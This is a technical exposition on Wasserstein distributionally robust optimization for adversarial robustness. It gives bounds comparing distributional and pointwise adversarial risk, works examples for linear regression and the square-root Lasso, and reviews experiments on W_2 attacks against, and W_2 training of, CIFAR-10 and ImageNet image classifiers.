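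Lipschitz losses allow a bound that does not depend on where the inputs lie, even if the loss is unbounded. Suppose π moves x by a distance d greater than ε. The point at distance ε on the line from x to x′ lies in the attacker's ball, so its loss is at most ℓ*(x, y), and the loss at x′ is at most L(d − ε) higher. V_p(ε) − R(ε) is therefore at most L times the largest possible average of max(d − ε, 0) when the average of d^p is at most ε^p. That maximum gives

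V_p(ε) ≤ R(ε) + L ε (p − 1)^{p−1} / p^p.

The factor multiplying Lε is 1 for p = 1 (with 0⁰ = 1), 0.25 for p = 2, 0.105 for p = 4 and 0.039 for p = 10, and it is roughly 1/(2.7p) for large p. For a Lipschitz loss, V_p(ε) therefore tends to R(ε) as p grows. The bound is weak for a network with a large L, and it does not apply to the 0-1 loss, which is not Lipschitz.

### Losses that grow faster than distance to the power p

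For an unbounded loss, V_p(ε) can be infinite while R(ε) is small. Mohajerin Esfahani and Kuhn give an example with p = 1, loss x² and all the mass at 0. The attacker moves a share ε/t of the mass to a distant point t and leaves the rest at 0. The average distance moved is (ε/t) × t = ε, so the new distribution is in the W_1 ball for every t > ε. Its expected loss is (ε/t) × t² = εt, which grows without limit as t increases. With ε = 0.1, moving one thousandth of the mass to 100 gives a loss of 10, and moving one millionth to 100,000 gives a loss of 10,000. The pointwise adversary can cause a loss of only ε² = 0.01.

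The same attack works for any finite p. Moving a share (ε/t)^p of the probability mass a distance t uses exactly the budget ε^p and contributes ε^p × ℓ(t)/t^p to the expected loss. If the loss grows faster than t^p, this contribution is unbounded, and Gao and Kleywegt prove that V_p(ε) is then infinite at every positive radius. In the dual formula, the maximum over x′ is infinite for every finite λ because the loss grows faster than the distance penalty λt^p.

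If the loss grows at the same rate as t^p, the worst-case loss is finite and the optimal dual multiplier is at least κ, the limit of ℓ(t)/t^p. If the multiplier is greater than κ, a worst-case distribution exists. If it equals κ, one may not exist, as with the loss max(0, x − 1), where the multiplier and κ are both 1.

Gao and Kleywegt conclude that p should be at least as large as the growth rate of the loss. The squared error of a linear model grows quadratically, so it needs p ≥ 2, and for p = 2 the worst case has a closed formula. The outputs of a ReLU network grow at most linearly with the input, and the cross-entropy grows at most linearly with the outputs, so V_p(ε) is finite even for p = 1. If an exponential loss is applied to an output that grows linearly, V_p(ε) is infinite for every finite p. The adversarial risk can still be finite, so V_p does not tend to R here either.

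If the inputs lie in a bounded set and the loss is bounded on that set, V_p(ε) is finite. For images, this applies only if the attacker must keep every pixel within its valid range. Otherwise, the attacker can move a tiny share of the images to pixel values far outside that range, and if the loss grows fast enough, those few images dominate the average.

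## Exact and first-order calculations

For linear regression with squared loss, V_p(ε) has a formula for every p ≥ 2, so we can calculate exactly how it differs from R(ε). For other smooth losses, the gradient at each input determines how fast both risks rise as the budget grows from zero. In both calculations the attacker assigns a separate budget to each input, and p limits how unequal these budgets can be.

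### A separate budget for each data point

A linear regression model predicts y as β·x, so its residual on training point i is r_i = β·x_i − y_i and its loss is r_i². If the attacker moves x_i by a vector u, the residual becomes r_i + β·u. The dual norm ‖β‖_* is the largest value of β·u over moves u of length 1, so a move of length t can increase |r_i| by at most t‖β‖_*. The worst loss within distance t is therefore (|r_i| + t‖β‖_*)².

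Stefansson and colleagues prove that, on a training sample of n points and for 2 ≤ p < ∞,

V_p(ε) = max (1/n) Σ (|r_i| + t_i‖β‖_*)², over all t_i ≥ 0 with (1/n) Σ t_i^p ≤ ε^p.

For p = ∞ the constraint is t_i ≤ ε for every i.

The right side is the loss under the best attack that leaves every point whole. The squared loss is convex in x, so the earlier argument against splitting a point, which needs a concave loss, does not apply. But we can look at the loss as a function of the budget spent. A move of length t uses c = t^p of the budget and produces the loss

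r_i² + 2|r_i|‖β‖_* c^{1/p} + ‖β‖_*² c^{2/p}.

For p ≥ 2 both exponents are at most 1, so the loss is a concave function of c. Splitting a point's mass between two distances therefore never gives a higher loss than moving all of it by the one distance that uses the same budget. For p < 2 the squared loss grows faster than the p-th power of the distance, so V_p(ε) is infinite unless β = 0.

For p = ∞ the attacker uses the full budget on every point, which gives the adversarial risk:

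V_∞(ε) = R(ε) = (1/n) Σ (|r_i| + ε‖β‖_*)².

(The corollary in which Stefansson and colleagues state this case omits the factor 1/n.)

For p = 2 we expand the square:

(1/n) Σ r_i² + 2‖β‖_* (1/n) Σ |r_i|t_i + ‖β‖_*² (1/n) Σ t_i².

The last term equals ε²‖β‖_*² however the attacker divides the full budget. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of |r_i|t_i is at most ε times the root mean square (RMS) of the residuals, with equality when t_i is proportional to |r_i|. Hence

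V_2(ε) = (RMS + ε‖β‖_*)².

Minimising V_2 is the same as minimising RMS + ε‖β‖_*. If the attacker's norm is ℓ∞, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights, and this is the square-root Lasso, which Alexandre Belloni, Victor Chernozhukov and Lie Wang proposed in 2011. Like the Lasso, it sets many weights to exactly zero. Jose Blanchet and co-workers showed in 2019 that the square-root Lasso is DRO over a W_2 ball.

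Suppose the sample has two points with residuals 1 and 3, the dual norm ‖β‖_* is 1, and ε = 0.5. Without an attacker, the average squared loss is (1 + 9)/2 = 5. For p between 2 and ∞, the best budgets t_i make (|r_i| + t_i‖β‖_*)/t_i^{p−1} equal for all points, and we have to find them numerically.

| p | Budget for residual 1 | Budget for residual 3 | V_p(0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.224 | 0.671 | 7.486 |
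| 4 | 0.410 | 0.558 | 7.323 |
| 10 | 0.471 | 0.519 | 7.273 |
| ∞ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 7.25 |

For p = 2 the attacker moves the badly predicted point three times as far as the other one. The advantage over equal budgets is

V_2(ε) − R(ε) = 2ε‖β‖_* (RMS − average of |r_i|),

which is 2 × 0.5 × (2.236 − 2) = 0.236 here. The gap is zero if all residuals have the same size. If the residuals follow a normal distribution with mean 0, their average size is about 80% of the RMS, so the gap is about 0.4 ε‖β‖_* RMS.

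Outliers make the gap between R and V_2 much larger. With 99 residuals of 0, one of 10, and the same ε and dual norm, the RMS residual is 1 and the average absolute residual is 0.1, so R(0.5) = 1.35 and V_2(0.5) = 2.25. For p = 2 the attacker moves only the outlier, by 5, which is ten times ε.

### When uneven budgets gain nothing

An uneven budget pays under squared loss because the slope of the loss grows with the residual. The absolute error |r_i| has the same slope everywhere. Moving x_i by t raises it by at most t‖β‖_* whatever the residual, so only the average distance matters, and for every p this average is at most ε. All the risks then coincide:

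R(ε) = V_p(ε) = average of |r_i| + ε‖β‖_* for every p ≥ 1.

In the example with residuals 1 and 3, they all equal 2.5.

For p = 1, Shafieezadeh-Abadeh, Kuhn and Mohajerin Esfahani (2019), in *Regularization via Mass Transportation*, derive a formula of this kind for a class of losses. If the loss is a convex function of the residual with largest slope L, the labels are fixed and the inputs can be any vectors, then V_1(ε) is the average loss plus εL‖β‖_*. So for these models, the common practice of adding a multiple of a norm of the weights to the training loss is equivalent to DRO over a W_1 ball.

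The adversarial risk can be far smaller than V_1. Suppose the loss is the Huber loss, which is r²/2 for |r| ≤ 2 and continues as a straight line for larger residuals, so that L = 2. Suppose also that every residual is 0 and ε‖β‖_* = 0.5. The pointwise adversary raises every residual to 0.5, so R(ε) = 0.125. The distributional adversary can cause a loss arbitrarily close to V_1(ε) = 0.5 × 2 = 1 by moving a tiny share of the mass very far, as with the loss max(0, x − 1) in the previous section. Shafieezadeh-Abadeh and colleagues construct a sequence of such attacks, each of which moves a share γ of a single training point a distance of nε/γ, with γ shrinking to zero. The norm penalty therefore accounts for a tiny fraction of extreme inputs, which the pointwise adversary cannot produce.

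### What p changes in the fitted model

The differences so far concern a fixed β. Stefansson and colleagues also study the β that minimises V_p. They assume that y_i = β°·x_i + e_i, where β° contains the true weights and e_i is noise, and they measure the in-sample error, which is the average squared difference between β·x_i and β°·x_i over the training inputs. Let q be the number with 1/p + 1/q = 1, so that q = 2 for p = 2 and q = 1 for p = ∞. Let e_q be the q-th-power average of the noise, ((1/n) Σ |e_i|^q)^{1/q}. If ε is greater than 2‖Σ e_i x_i‖/(n e_q), then

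in-sample error ≤ 6ε e_q‖β°‖_* + 2ε²‖β°‖_*².

The choice of p affects this bound only through e_q. In a large sample with normally distributed noise of standard deviation σ, e_q is between about 0.8σ and σ for all p from 2 to ∞, so at a given ε the first term varies by at most a quarter.

The smallest radius for which the bound holds does not depend on the noise level, because ‖Σ e_i x_i‖ and e_q both grow in proportion to the noise and their ratio stays the same. The user can therefore choose ε without estimating σ, whereas the ordinary Lasso requires that estimate. This is called the pivotal property. It was known for p = 2 and p = ∞, and Stefansson and colleagues extend it to every p in between.

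If the noise is normal and no entry of any x_i exceeds M in absolute value, a radius proportional to M√(log d / n) is large enough with high probability, where d is the number of features. The in-sample error then shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n. It shrinks as 1/n if the attacker's norm is ℓ∞, few of the true weights are nonzero, and the data meet the restricted eigenvalue condition, which rules out features that nearly duplicate one another. Both rates hold for every p from 2 to ∞. In simulations with p = 2, 3, 6 and ∞, Stefansson and colleagues found a rate of 1/n with ten independent features and 1/√n with two features whose correlation approached 1 as the sample grew.

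These are upper bounds, so one p may still do much better than the others on some datasets, as Stefansson and colleagues acknowledge. The rates also require ε to shrink as the sample grows. If the designer fixes ε at a real attacker's budget, the bound stops improving as the sample grows, since both of its terms depend on ε. More data then don't remove the bias towards small weights.

At large radii, p has a visible effect. Consider weights close to zero, for which the residuals are close to −y_i. To first order in β,

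V_p(ε) ≈ (1/n) Σ y_i² − 2β·(1/n) Σ y_i x_i + 2ε‖β‖_* y_q,

where y_q is the q-th-power average of the |y_i|. The second term is the gain from using the features, and the third is the attacker's gain from those weights. Since V_p is convex in β, the model that always predicts 0 is optimal exactly when ε ≥ ‖Σ y_i x_i‖/(n y_q). The average y_q is larger for q = 2 than for q = 1, so the square-root Lasso reaches the zero model at a smaller radius than adversarial training does. For labels that follow a normal distribution around 0, the radius is about 80% as large.

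When the data have more features than points, many choices of β fit every label exactly. Below some positive radius, minimising V_p selects the exact fit with the smallest dual norm, so the robust model still reproduces all the noise in the labels. This threshold is the same for all p > 2, including p = ∞, and is usually larger for p = 2. When all residuals are 0 and p > 2, the attacker's only optimal choice is to give every point the same budget, so allowing small residuals adds about 2ε‖β‖_* times their average size to the risk. For p = 2, every division of the budget is equally good when the residuals are 0, so the attacker can match the budgets to any residuals that appear, which adds 2ε‖β‖_* times their RMS. The RMS is normally larger than the average size, so exact fitting remains optimal up to a larger radius. In simulations with 30 points and 60 features, Stefansson and colleagues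 saw exact fitting end at the same radius for p = 3, 6 and ∞ and at a larger one for p = 2.

### Small budgets and other losses

Most losses have no such formula, but for small ε only the gradient of the loss at each input matters. Let g_i be the dual norm of the gradient of ℓ with respect to x at point i. Moving x_i a small distance t_i in the best direction raises the loss by about t_i g_i. The attacker therefore maximises the average of t_i g_i while keeping the average of t_i^p at or below ε^p. Hölder's inequality, which generalises the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, gives the maximum, εG_q, where G_q is the q-th-power average of the g_i. The attacker reaches it with

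t_i = ε (g_i/G_q)^{q−1}.

Hence, for small ε,

V_p(ε) ≈ E_P[ℓ(x, y)] + ε G_q.

The formula comes from *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems* (Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues, 2020), which proves it for 1 < p < ∞, assuming that the loss has a continuous gradient in x that grows no faster than the (p − 1)-th power of the size of x. Bai and colleagues apply it to neural networks and include p = ∞, where q = 1 and G_1 is the mean gradient norm. For p = ∞, the equality gives a short proof. V_∞(ε) is the average over inputs of the worst loss in each ball, and each worst loss initially increases at the rate g_i as ε grows from zero. If the loss is Lipschitz, the average therefore initially increases at the mean of these rates.

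For squared loss, g_i = 2|r_i|‖β‖_*, so the gradient norms in the example with residuals 1 and 3 are 2 and 6. Their mean is 4 and their RMS is 4.472.

| p | First-order value at ε = 0.5 | Exact value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5 + 0.5 × 4.472 = 7.236 | 7.486 |
| ∞ | 5 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.0 | 7.25 |

Both first-order values are too low by 0.25, the term ε²‖β‖_*² that the approximation drops. Because the two errors are equal, the difference between the first-order values, 0.236, equals the gap between the two risks. At ε = 0.05 the error in each value would be 0.0025.

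The approximation also gives the best attack to first order. Under the ℓ∞ norm, this attack adds the same amount to every pixel with a positive gradient and subtracts it from every pixel with a negative one. For p = ∞, the exponent q − 1 is zero, so every image moves by the full ε, and the attack is the fast gradient sign method. For finite p, the direction is the same but the distance depends on the image, and for p = 2 it is proportional to g_i. Bai and colleagues use this rule to build attacks on networks.

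The first-order gap between V_2 and R depends on how much gradient norms vary across inputs. Suppose the norm is 0.1 for 90% of images and 5 for the other 10%. Then G_1 = 0.59 and G_2 = 1.58, so with a small budget the distributional adversary with p = 2 raises the risk 2.7 times as much as the pointwise adversary. Bartl and colleagues propose G_q as a measure of a network's sensitivity, since it requires only one gradient per input and no search for adversarial examples.

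They also study what happens when the designer refits the model for each ε. At ε = 0, the smallest achievable V_p increases with ε at the same rate as V_p for the ordinary best model, so to first order refitting gains nothing. For example, suppose a regression has one feature with mean square 1, an ordinary best weight of 2 and an RMS residual of 1. For p = 2 and ε = 0.1, the ordinary model has V_2 = (1 + 0.2)² = 1.44. The best robust weight is about 1.90 and lowers V_2 only to 1.428. At ε = 0.5, refitting lowers V_2 from 4 to 3.48. The gain grows roughly with the square of the budget, so robust training helps little against very small attacks.

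If several models tie for the lowest risk without an attacker, the theorem uses the one with the smallest G_q, and choosing it can bring a first-order gain. This could matter for large networks, which can often fit the training data in many ways. But the theorem assumes that a best model without an attacker exists. None exists if a network classifies every training point correctly, because scaling up its last layer brings the cross-entropy ever closer to 0 without reaching it.

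For the square-root Lasso, Bartl and colleagues calculate how the weights move. With uncorrelated features of mean square 1, each nonzero weight moves towards zero by about ε × RMS, whatever its size. With a Euclidean attacker, all weights shrink by the same proportion. On 2,000 simulated observations with ten features, the approximation for the square-root Lasso was close to the exact solution. If the noise is normal and independent of the features, the weights shift in the same direction for p = 2 and p = ∞, but the shift for p = ∞ is about 80% as large.

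*Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) derives an explicit second-order term to improve on the first-order approximation, and gives a method for constructing further terms.

### Why deep networks can behave differently

In a linear model, the worst direction is the same for every input up to sign, and the loss keeps rising along it, so the attacker's maximum has a closed form. In a deep network, the worst direction varies from image to image and can change as the perturbation grows. The formula for regression therefore does not show how well approximate attacks find the maximum in a deep network, or how far real images lie from the network's errors.

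The first-order approximation applies to any network that is smooth around the data, but it uses only the loss and its gradient at the data points. Suppose the nominal distribution has all its mass at 0, and the loss is 0 up to a distance of 0.1 and then rises with slope 10. The gradient at 0 is zero, so the approximation predicts no increase for any p, but R(0.2) = 1. For p = 2, an attacker can raise the average loss even at ε = 0.05, where R is still 0. Moving a sixteenth of the mass by 0.2 uses the whole budget and gives an average loss of 0.0625. The same error can occur with a ReLU network, because the gradient at a data point does not reflect a kink a short distance away.

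The approximation is also useless for the error rate, since the 0-1 loss has zero gradient everywhere except at the decision boundary. And it requires the data to lie in the interior of the input space. If the attacker must keep pixel values in their valid range, any image with a completely black pixel lies on the edge of that space. The gradient may then point towards impossible values, in which case G_q overstates what the attacker can do.

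How small the budget must be has to be determined by experiment. Bai and colleagues conclude that an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the usual one for CIFAR-10, is too large for the loss of most networks to be approximately linear, and that the formula underestimates the loss. They used the formula to estimate a lower bound on the share of a network's accuracy that survives an attack, but at 8/255 the estimate for some networks was higher than the share that survived an actual attack.

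## Experiments with neural networks

The equality R(ε) = V_∞(ε) is a theorem, so experiments cannot confirm or refute it. For finite p, attacks can move some images farther than others, and experiments can measure how well approximate attacks use this freedom and how much training against them helps a network.

Most of these experiments report accuracy, which is 1 minus the expected 0-1 loss. An attack on a set of test images produces one distribution in the Wasserstein ball, and accuracy under the worst distribution in the ball is the same or lower. High accuracy under attack can therefore mean that the network is robust or that the attack is weak. The W_2 ball contains the W_∞ ball of the same radius, so a W_2 attack is weak if it leaves a network more accurate than a pointwise attack with the same radius does.

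### A stored budget for every training image

In 2017, Staib and Jegelka trained networks on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, with an ℓ∞ budget of ε = 0.1. Their algorithm stores a budget ε_i for each training image and starts with all of them at 0.1. It then repeats four steps:

1. Draw a batch of images and add up the p-th powers of their stored budgets.
2. Attack the batch, dividing this total among its images in the most damaging way the attack can find.
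3. Store the distance that each image moved as its new budget.
4. Adjust the network to do better on the perturbed images.

Redistributing ε_i^p among the images in a batch doesn't change the batch's total, so the average over the training set stays at ε^p. The fastest version takes a single attack step and uses the first-order rule to split the total among the images, so images with larger gradient norms move farther. A slower version takes 15 steps.

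Staib and Jegelka ran the fast version with p = 2, 3, 4 and 7. As p grew, the stored budgets clustered around 0.1, and the robustness of the trained networks approached that of a network trained with the fast gradient sign method. This clustering is expected from the first-order rule, because an image with ten times the gradient norm of another moves ten times as far for p = 2 but only about 1.5 times as far for p = 7.

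The experiments also compared training methods by attacking the trained networks with an iterated pointwise attack of budget up to 0.2. Ordinary adversarial training with a 15-step attack gave the lowest test error. The 15-step version for p = 2 did about as well as one-step adversarial training. The ranking was the same when the test attack used the Euclidean norm.

Staib and Jegelka offer two explanations. DRO training may have stopped short of its optimum, or training against a stronger adversary may increase the network's pointwise loss. They have some evidence for the first. With batches of 128 images, the one-step version was unstable and did poorly even on clean images, but it became much more stable as the batches grew to 1,024. The method can shift budget between images only within a batch, and in 25 passes through the data each image's budget changes only 25 times, while the network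 keeps changing. The 15-step version used batches of 128, so it may have had the same problem.

The other explanation is that a pointwise test favours pointwise training. By definition, the network with the lowest R(0.1) on the training sample has a pointwise loss at that budget no higher than that of the network with the lowest V_2(0.1). One would also have to test both networks with a W_2 attack to see whether DRO training has a compensating advantage, and nobody had such an attack in 2017. Bai and colleagues noted in 2023 that even papers that motivated their training with distributional adversaries had tested the results with pointwise attacks.

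### An attack with one budget for the whole test set

Bai and colleagues built such an attack from projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard pointwise attack. PGD takes small steps that raise the loss and pulls the image back into its ε-ball whenever it leaves. Their version for p = 2 treats all test images together:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at each image.
2. Move each image in its worst direction, by a distance proportional to its gradient norm.
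3. Compute the RMS of the distances between the images and their originals. If it exceeds ε, shrink all the displacements by the same factor.

Strictly, step 3 should use the best transport plan between the original and the perturbed images. Finding that plan takes a lot of computation, so Bai and colleagues pair each image with its own perturbed version. This pairing can only overstate the Wasserstein distance, so the attack stays inside the ball. For p = ∞, every image gets the same step length, and the algorithm becomes ordinary PGD. *Distributional Adversarial Attacks and Training in Deep Hedging* (2025) applies a similar attack to networks that hedge financial risks. One variant treats the budget and direction of each price path's perturbation as separate variables and updates both at every step.

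The choice of loss mattered a great deal. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss takes the score that a network gives to the correct label, subtracts the highest score among the other labels, divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores overall, and reverses the sign. With scores of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −0.5 if the correct label has the 5 and 0.5 if it has the 3. The loss is negative as long as the network is right. Bai and colleagues replaced every positive value with 0 and called the result the rectified DLR (ReDLR) loss. Once the network misclassifies an image, the gradient of the ReDLR loss is zero, so the attack stops moving that image and can use the remaining budget on others.

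The experiments tested leading networks from RobustBench, a public ranking of robust image classifiers, on the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10. The pointwise results come from AutoAttack, a standard combination of several attacks. The table gives the average accuracy under each attack.

| Norm and radius | AutoAttack (p = ∞) | W_2 attack, cross-entropy | W_2 attack, DLR | W_2 attack, ReDLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
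| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.66% | 61.32% | 79.00% | 45.46% |
| ℓ2, 1/2 | 75.78% | 74.62% | 78.69% | 61.69% |

With the DLR loss, the networks kept 79.00% accuracy at a radius of 8/255, far more than under AutoAttack. The accuracy is high because the attack is weak, not because the networks are robust. The DLR loss lies between −1 and 0 for a correctly classified image but can become very large for a misclassified one. The attack can therefore use much of its budget to increase the loss on images that are already misclassified, which does not lower accuracy. A pointwise attack avoids this problem because each image has its own budget.

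With the ReDLR loss, accuracy was 12 points lower than under AutoAttack for the ℓ∞ norm and 14 points lower for the Euclidean norm. The drop varied widely between networks. Two large networks of the same architecture, one by Sven Gowal and co-workers and one by Sylvestre-Alvise Rebuffi and co-workers, had nearly the same pointwise accuracy under AutoAttack (66.1% and 66.6%), but their accuracy under the W_2 attack was 59.3% and 48.0%.

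### Stronger attacks on the same networks

The ReDLR attack still wastes budget compared with the greedy procedure, which is the best attack under the 0-1 loss. It moves images past the boundary, and it also moves images that it never turns into errors.

The pointwise results for one network are enough to show how much budget a better attack could use. The network uses the small ResNet-18 architecture and classifies 84.59% of the clean test images correctly. Bai and colleagues measured its accuracy under pointwise attacks as 79.25% at radius 2/255, 72.74% at 4/255 and 55.54% at 8/255. Each image that becomes misclassified between two radii uses an amount of budget no greater than the square of the larger radius. The table gives these amounts as shares of the W_2 budget at 8/255.

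| Distance to an error | Share of images | Largest possible cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (already wrong) | 15.4% | 0 |
| Up to 2/255 | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| 2/255 to 4/255 | 6.5% | 1.6% |
| 4/255 to 8/255 | 17.2% | 17.2% |

A W_2 adversary can therefore cause every error in the table with at most 19% of the budget and use the rest on the other images. A radius of 3.5/255 would be enough to cause these errors, so the network's true accuracy at a W_2 radius of 4/255 is at most 55.54%. Accuracy under the ReDLR attack at that radius was 64.73%.

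*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* presents an attack that comes closer to the best one by separating the search for errors from the division of the budget:

1. For each correctly classified image, pick the wrong labels with the highest scores (three of them on CIFAR-10). For each, move the image in steps of ε/4 towards that label, for at most 16 steps.
2. When the prediction changes, locate the boundary by repeatedly halving the last step, and keep the nearest error found.
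3. Solve a linear program that decides which images to move to the errors found, within the shared budget.

This attack reduced the ResNet-18 network's accuracy to 25.19% at a perturbation size of 8/255, compared with 46.71% for the ReDLR attack. It also reduced accuracy more than ReDLR did on all the defended networks in the study. The table shows the average accuracy for p = 2 under the ℓ∞ norm.

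| Test images | Networks | Radius | ReDLR attack | Search and linear program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 8/255 | 45.6% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | 8/255 | 23.2% | 9.1% |
| ImageNet | 4 | 4/255 | 35.1% | 17.7% |

The linear program can also use the errors that other attacks find. Given the outputs of the ReDLR attack, run at both ε and 4ε and then moved back to the boundary, it reduced the ResNet-18 network's accuracy from 46.71% to 31.42%. Part of the gain comes from moving the errors back to the boundary, which frees budget for other images. Across four other attacks and the three image sets, this step lowered average accuracy by 3 to 20 points for p = 1 and p = 2. At p = ∞, the linear program changed accuracy by at most 0.06 points, as expected when no image can use budget left over from another.

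These lower accuracies are still upper bounds on the worst-case accuracy. For p = 1, on a ResNet-18 network for CIFAR-100, the new search reduced accuracy to 2.03%, while the linear program with the ReDLR attack's outputs reduced it to 0.00%. Pooling the errors from several searches could therefore lower some of the other figures.

*Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* also proves that a worst-case surrogate loss ranks all models in the same order as the 0-1 loss, for every finite sample and radius, only if the surrogate is a positive multiple of the 0-1 loss plus a constant for each label. Cross-entropy does not have this form. In one comparison on CIFAR-10, a network had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy loss under attack than the ResNet-18 network, for every p tested. Attacks can still use a surrogate to search for errors, but they should divide the budget to maximize the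 error rate itself.

### Training against a W_2 attack

In *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, Bai, He and colleagues (2025) further trained five RobustBench networks that already resisted pointwise attacks, this time against W_2 attacks. They started from TRADES, a form of adversarial training that fits into the Wasserstein framework. TRADES adds a penalty to the ordinary loss for the largest disagreement between the network's outputs on the clean and perturbed images. They replaced the pointwise attack in this penalty with a W_2 attack.

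Training on batches raises the problem that Staib and Jegelka had met, since a W_2 budget belongs to the whole training set. Bai and colleagues give each batch its own budget,

ε_B = ε × (RMS gradient norm in the batch) / (RMS gradient norm in the training set).

This rule scales each batch's budget with the size of its gradients, so if the gradients in a batch are 20% larger than usual, a budget of 8/255 becomes 9.6/255. The average of ε_B² over all batches is ε², so for a fixed network the batch attacks together form an allowed attack on the training set. Staib and Jegelka's method moves budget only between images in the same batch, while this rule also moves it between batches. The network changes after every batch, so the usual gradient size would have to be recomputed constantly. Bai and colleagues estimate it from a random tenth of the training images. Working batch by batch weakens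 the attack, leaving accuracy on the five networks 0 to 7 points higher than a W_2 attack on all the images at once.

They used the ReDLR loss for the attack but cross-entropy to update the network, because ReDLR is flat on misclassified images and a network could not learn from them. They first changed each network slightly, by resetting its last layer or adding noise to all its weights, and then trained it for up to 20 passes through 40,000 CIFAR-10 images. The table shows test accuracy before and after, with both attacks at 8/255. The networks are named after their makers, except for the original TRADES network.

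| Network | Extra data in its original training | Clean | Pointwise attack | W_2 attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES (2019) | None | 84.92 → 83.71 | 57.05 → 59.99 | 42.99 → 50.53 |
| Chen and Lee (2024) | None | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Gowal and co-workers (2020) | Real images | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| Cui and co-workers (2023) | 20 million generated images | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
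| Wang and co-workers (2023) | 20 million generated images | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

Accuracy under the W_2 attack rose for all five networks, by 5.4 points on average, but their clean accuracy fell. Pointwise accuracy rose only for the two networks trained without extra data. Bai and colleagues did not expect the method to improve every network, particularly those trained on very large synthetic datasets.

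These gains are uncertain for several reasons. Each row shows the best of eight training configurations, and for the Gowal network the other seven all lowered the W_2 accuracy. The pointwise figures come from a 20-step PGD attack, which is weaker than AutoAttack. The original TRADES network has 57.05% accuracy under PGD but 53.08% under AutoAttack. Measuring how much of the gain comes from the uneven budget would also require a run of ordinary pointwise fine-tuning of the same length, from the same disturbed starting points.

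The weakness of the W_2 attack is a more serious problem, because the same kind of attack was used to both train and test the networks. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* tested what appear to be the original Cui and Wang networks, since the architecture and clean accuracy match. Its attack reduced their accuracy to 35.17% and 34.73%, which is 16 to 18 points lower than under the ReDLR attack in the same study. Fine-tuning had raised their accuracy under the ReDLR attack by only 4 to 5 points. The fine-tuned networks may also resist the stronger attack better, or they may have adapted to the way the ReDLR attack divides its budget. The study tested only networks from RobustBench, so its results do not show which is true.

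### Training with a price on distance

*Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* (September 2026) fixes λ, the penalty on distance in the dual formula, so it has no budget to divide. The simplest way to train with this penalty is to run gradient ascent separately from each image, but the ascent often stops at a poor local maximum.

The paper proposes two improvements. In multi-start particle ascent, each image in a batch can switch to the perturbed version of another image in the batch if that gives a higher loss after subtracting the transport penalty, and the ascent continues from there. The other method trains a second network to produce the perturbations, with a design that ensures that exchanging destinations among images cannot shorten the total transport. The table shows results on CIFAR-10 under pointwise attacks with a Euclidean budget of 0.5.

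| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Training time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 93.12% | 14.76% | 0.20% | not given |
| Adversarial training | 90.05% | 53.37% | 50.26% | 659 |
| Price on distance, simple ascent | 90.08% | 52.41% | 48.86% | 1,320 |
| Price on distance, multi-start ascent | 91.39% | 55.31% | 54.47% | 3,612 |
| Price on distance, second network | 91.41% | 58.11% | 57.71% | 4,037 |

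With simple ascent, the distributional method does slightly worse than adversarial training against a pointwise attacker, much as on MNIST in 2017. With the better attacks it does better, by 4 and 7 points under AutoAttack. This fits Staib and Jegelka's suspicion that poor optimisation had limited their method. DRO training cannot reach a lower pointwise risk on the training sample than the exact minimiser of that risk, so the gain must come from easier optimisation, better generalisation or a different effective budget. A single test accuracy is not enough to distinguish these.

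The paper attributes the gain to less wasteful transport, measuring waste as the amount by which the average squared distance moved exceeds that of the best plan. The two most robust methods have the least waste, but this relationship does not hold among the others. One has seven times the waste of adversarial training and almost the same accuracy under AutoAttack (50.37%). Adversarial training's waste is only 0.0008, while the square of the test budget is 0.25, so the waste seems too small to explain a gain of 7 points by itself.

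The baseline accuracy in these comparisons is low, whereas all 19 networks trained for the Euclidean norm in Bai and colleagues' 2023 table kept at least 66% accuracy under pointwise attack at the same budget. *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* does not aim for record accuracy and omits the extra regularisation that leading networks use, so it is unclear whether its gains would carry over to them.

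The paper also reports tests of the networks on two newer collections of CIFAR-10-style photographs. The method with the second network reached 82.56% and 80.12% accuracy, better than adversarial training (80.28% and 76.81%) but worse than ordinary training (87.12% and 83.14%). On images with artificial noise, blur and weather effects, it averaged 82.77%, slightly above ordinary training's 81.92%. In a simulated task of balancing a pole on a cart, it kept the pole up longest in every variant of the physics. None of the image tests used a W_2 attack, so they do not show whether the networks withstand the adversary their training imitates.

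### Equal radii and a missing benchmark

The drop from 57.66% to 45.46% is between two attackers with the same radius. For p = 2, the radius limits an average over all images, including those the network already misclassifies, so the attacker can leave those unchanged and perturb others more. Some drop therefore follows from how the comparison is set up, and only its size is evidence about the network.

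On the ResNet-18 network, the stronger attack caused errors on about 30% of the test images, in addition to the errors that AutoAttack found. If the attack used its whole budget, it moved these images by roughly 13/255 to 14/255 in the RMS sense, and its search allowed changes of up to 32/255. Changes this large may alter an image's true label, so some of the "errors" may be reasonable answers for the changed image.

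One could instead match the attackers by the number of errors they cause. On the ResNet-18 network, a W_2 radius of at most 3.5/255 is enough to cause as many errors as AutoAttack found at 8/255. The matching radius differs from network to network, so no single W_2 radius corresponds to a given pointwise budget.

Comparisons between studies are harder still, because distributional attacks have no equivalent of AutoAttack. Bai and colleagues wrote in 2023 that no benchmark attack existed and used their own as the reference. A later attack lowered the average accuracy of ten CIFAR-10 networks by another 16 points. AutoAttack can count an image as an error if any of its component attacks succeeds within ε. This does not work when images share a budget, because the successful perturbations may together exceed it.

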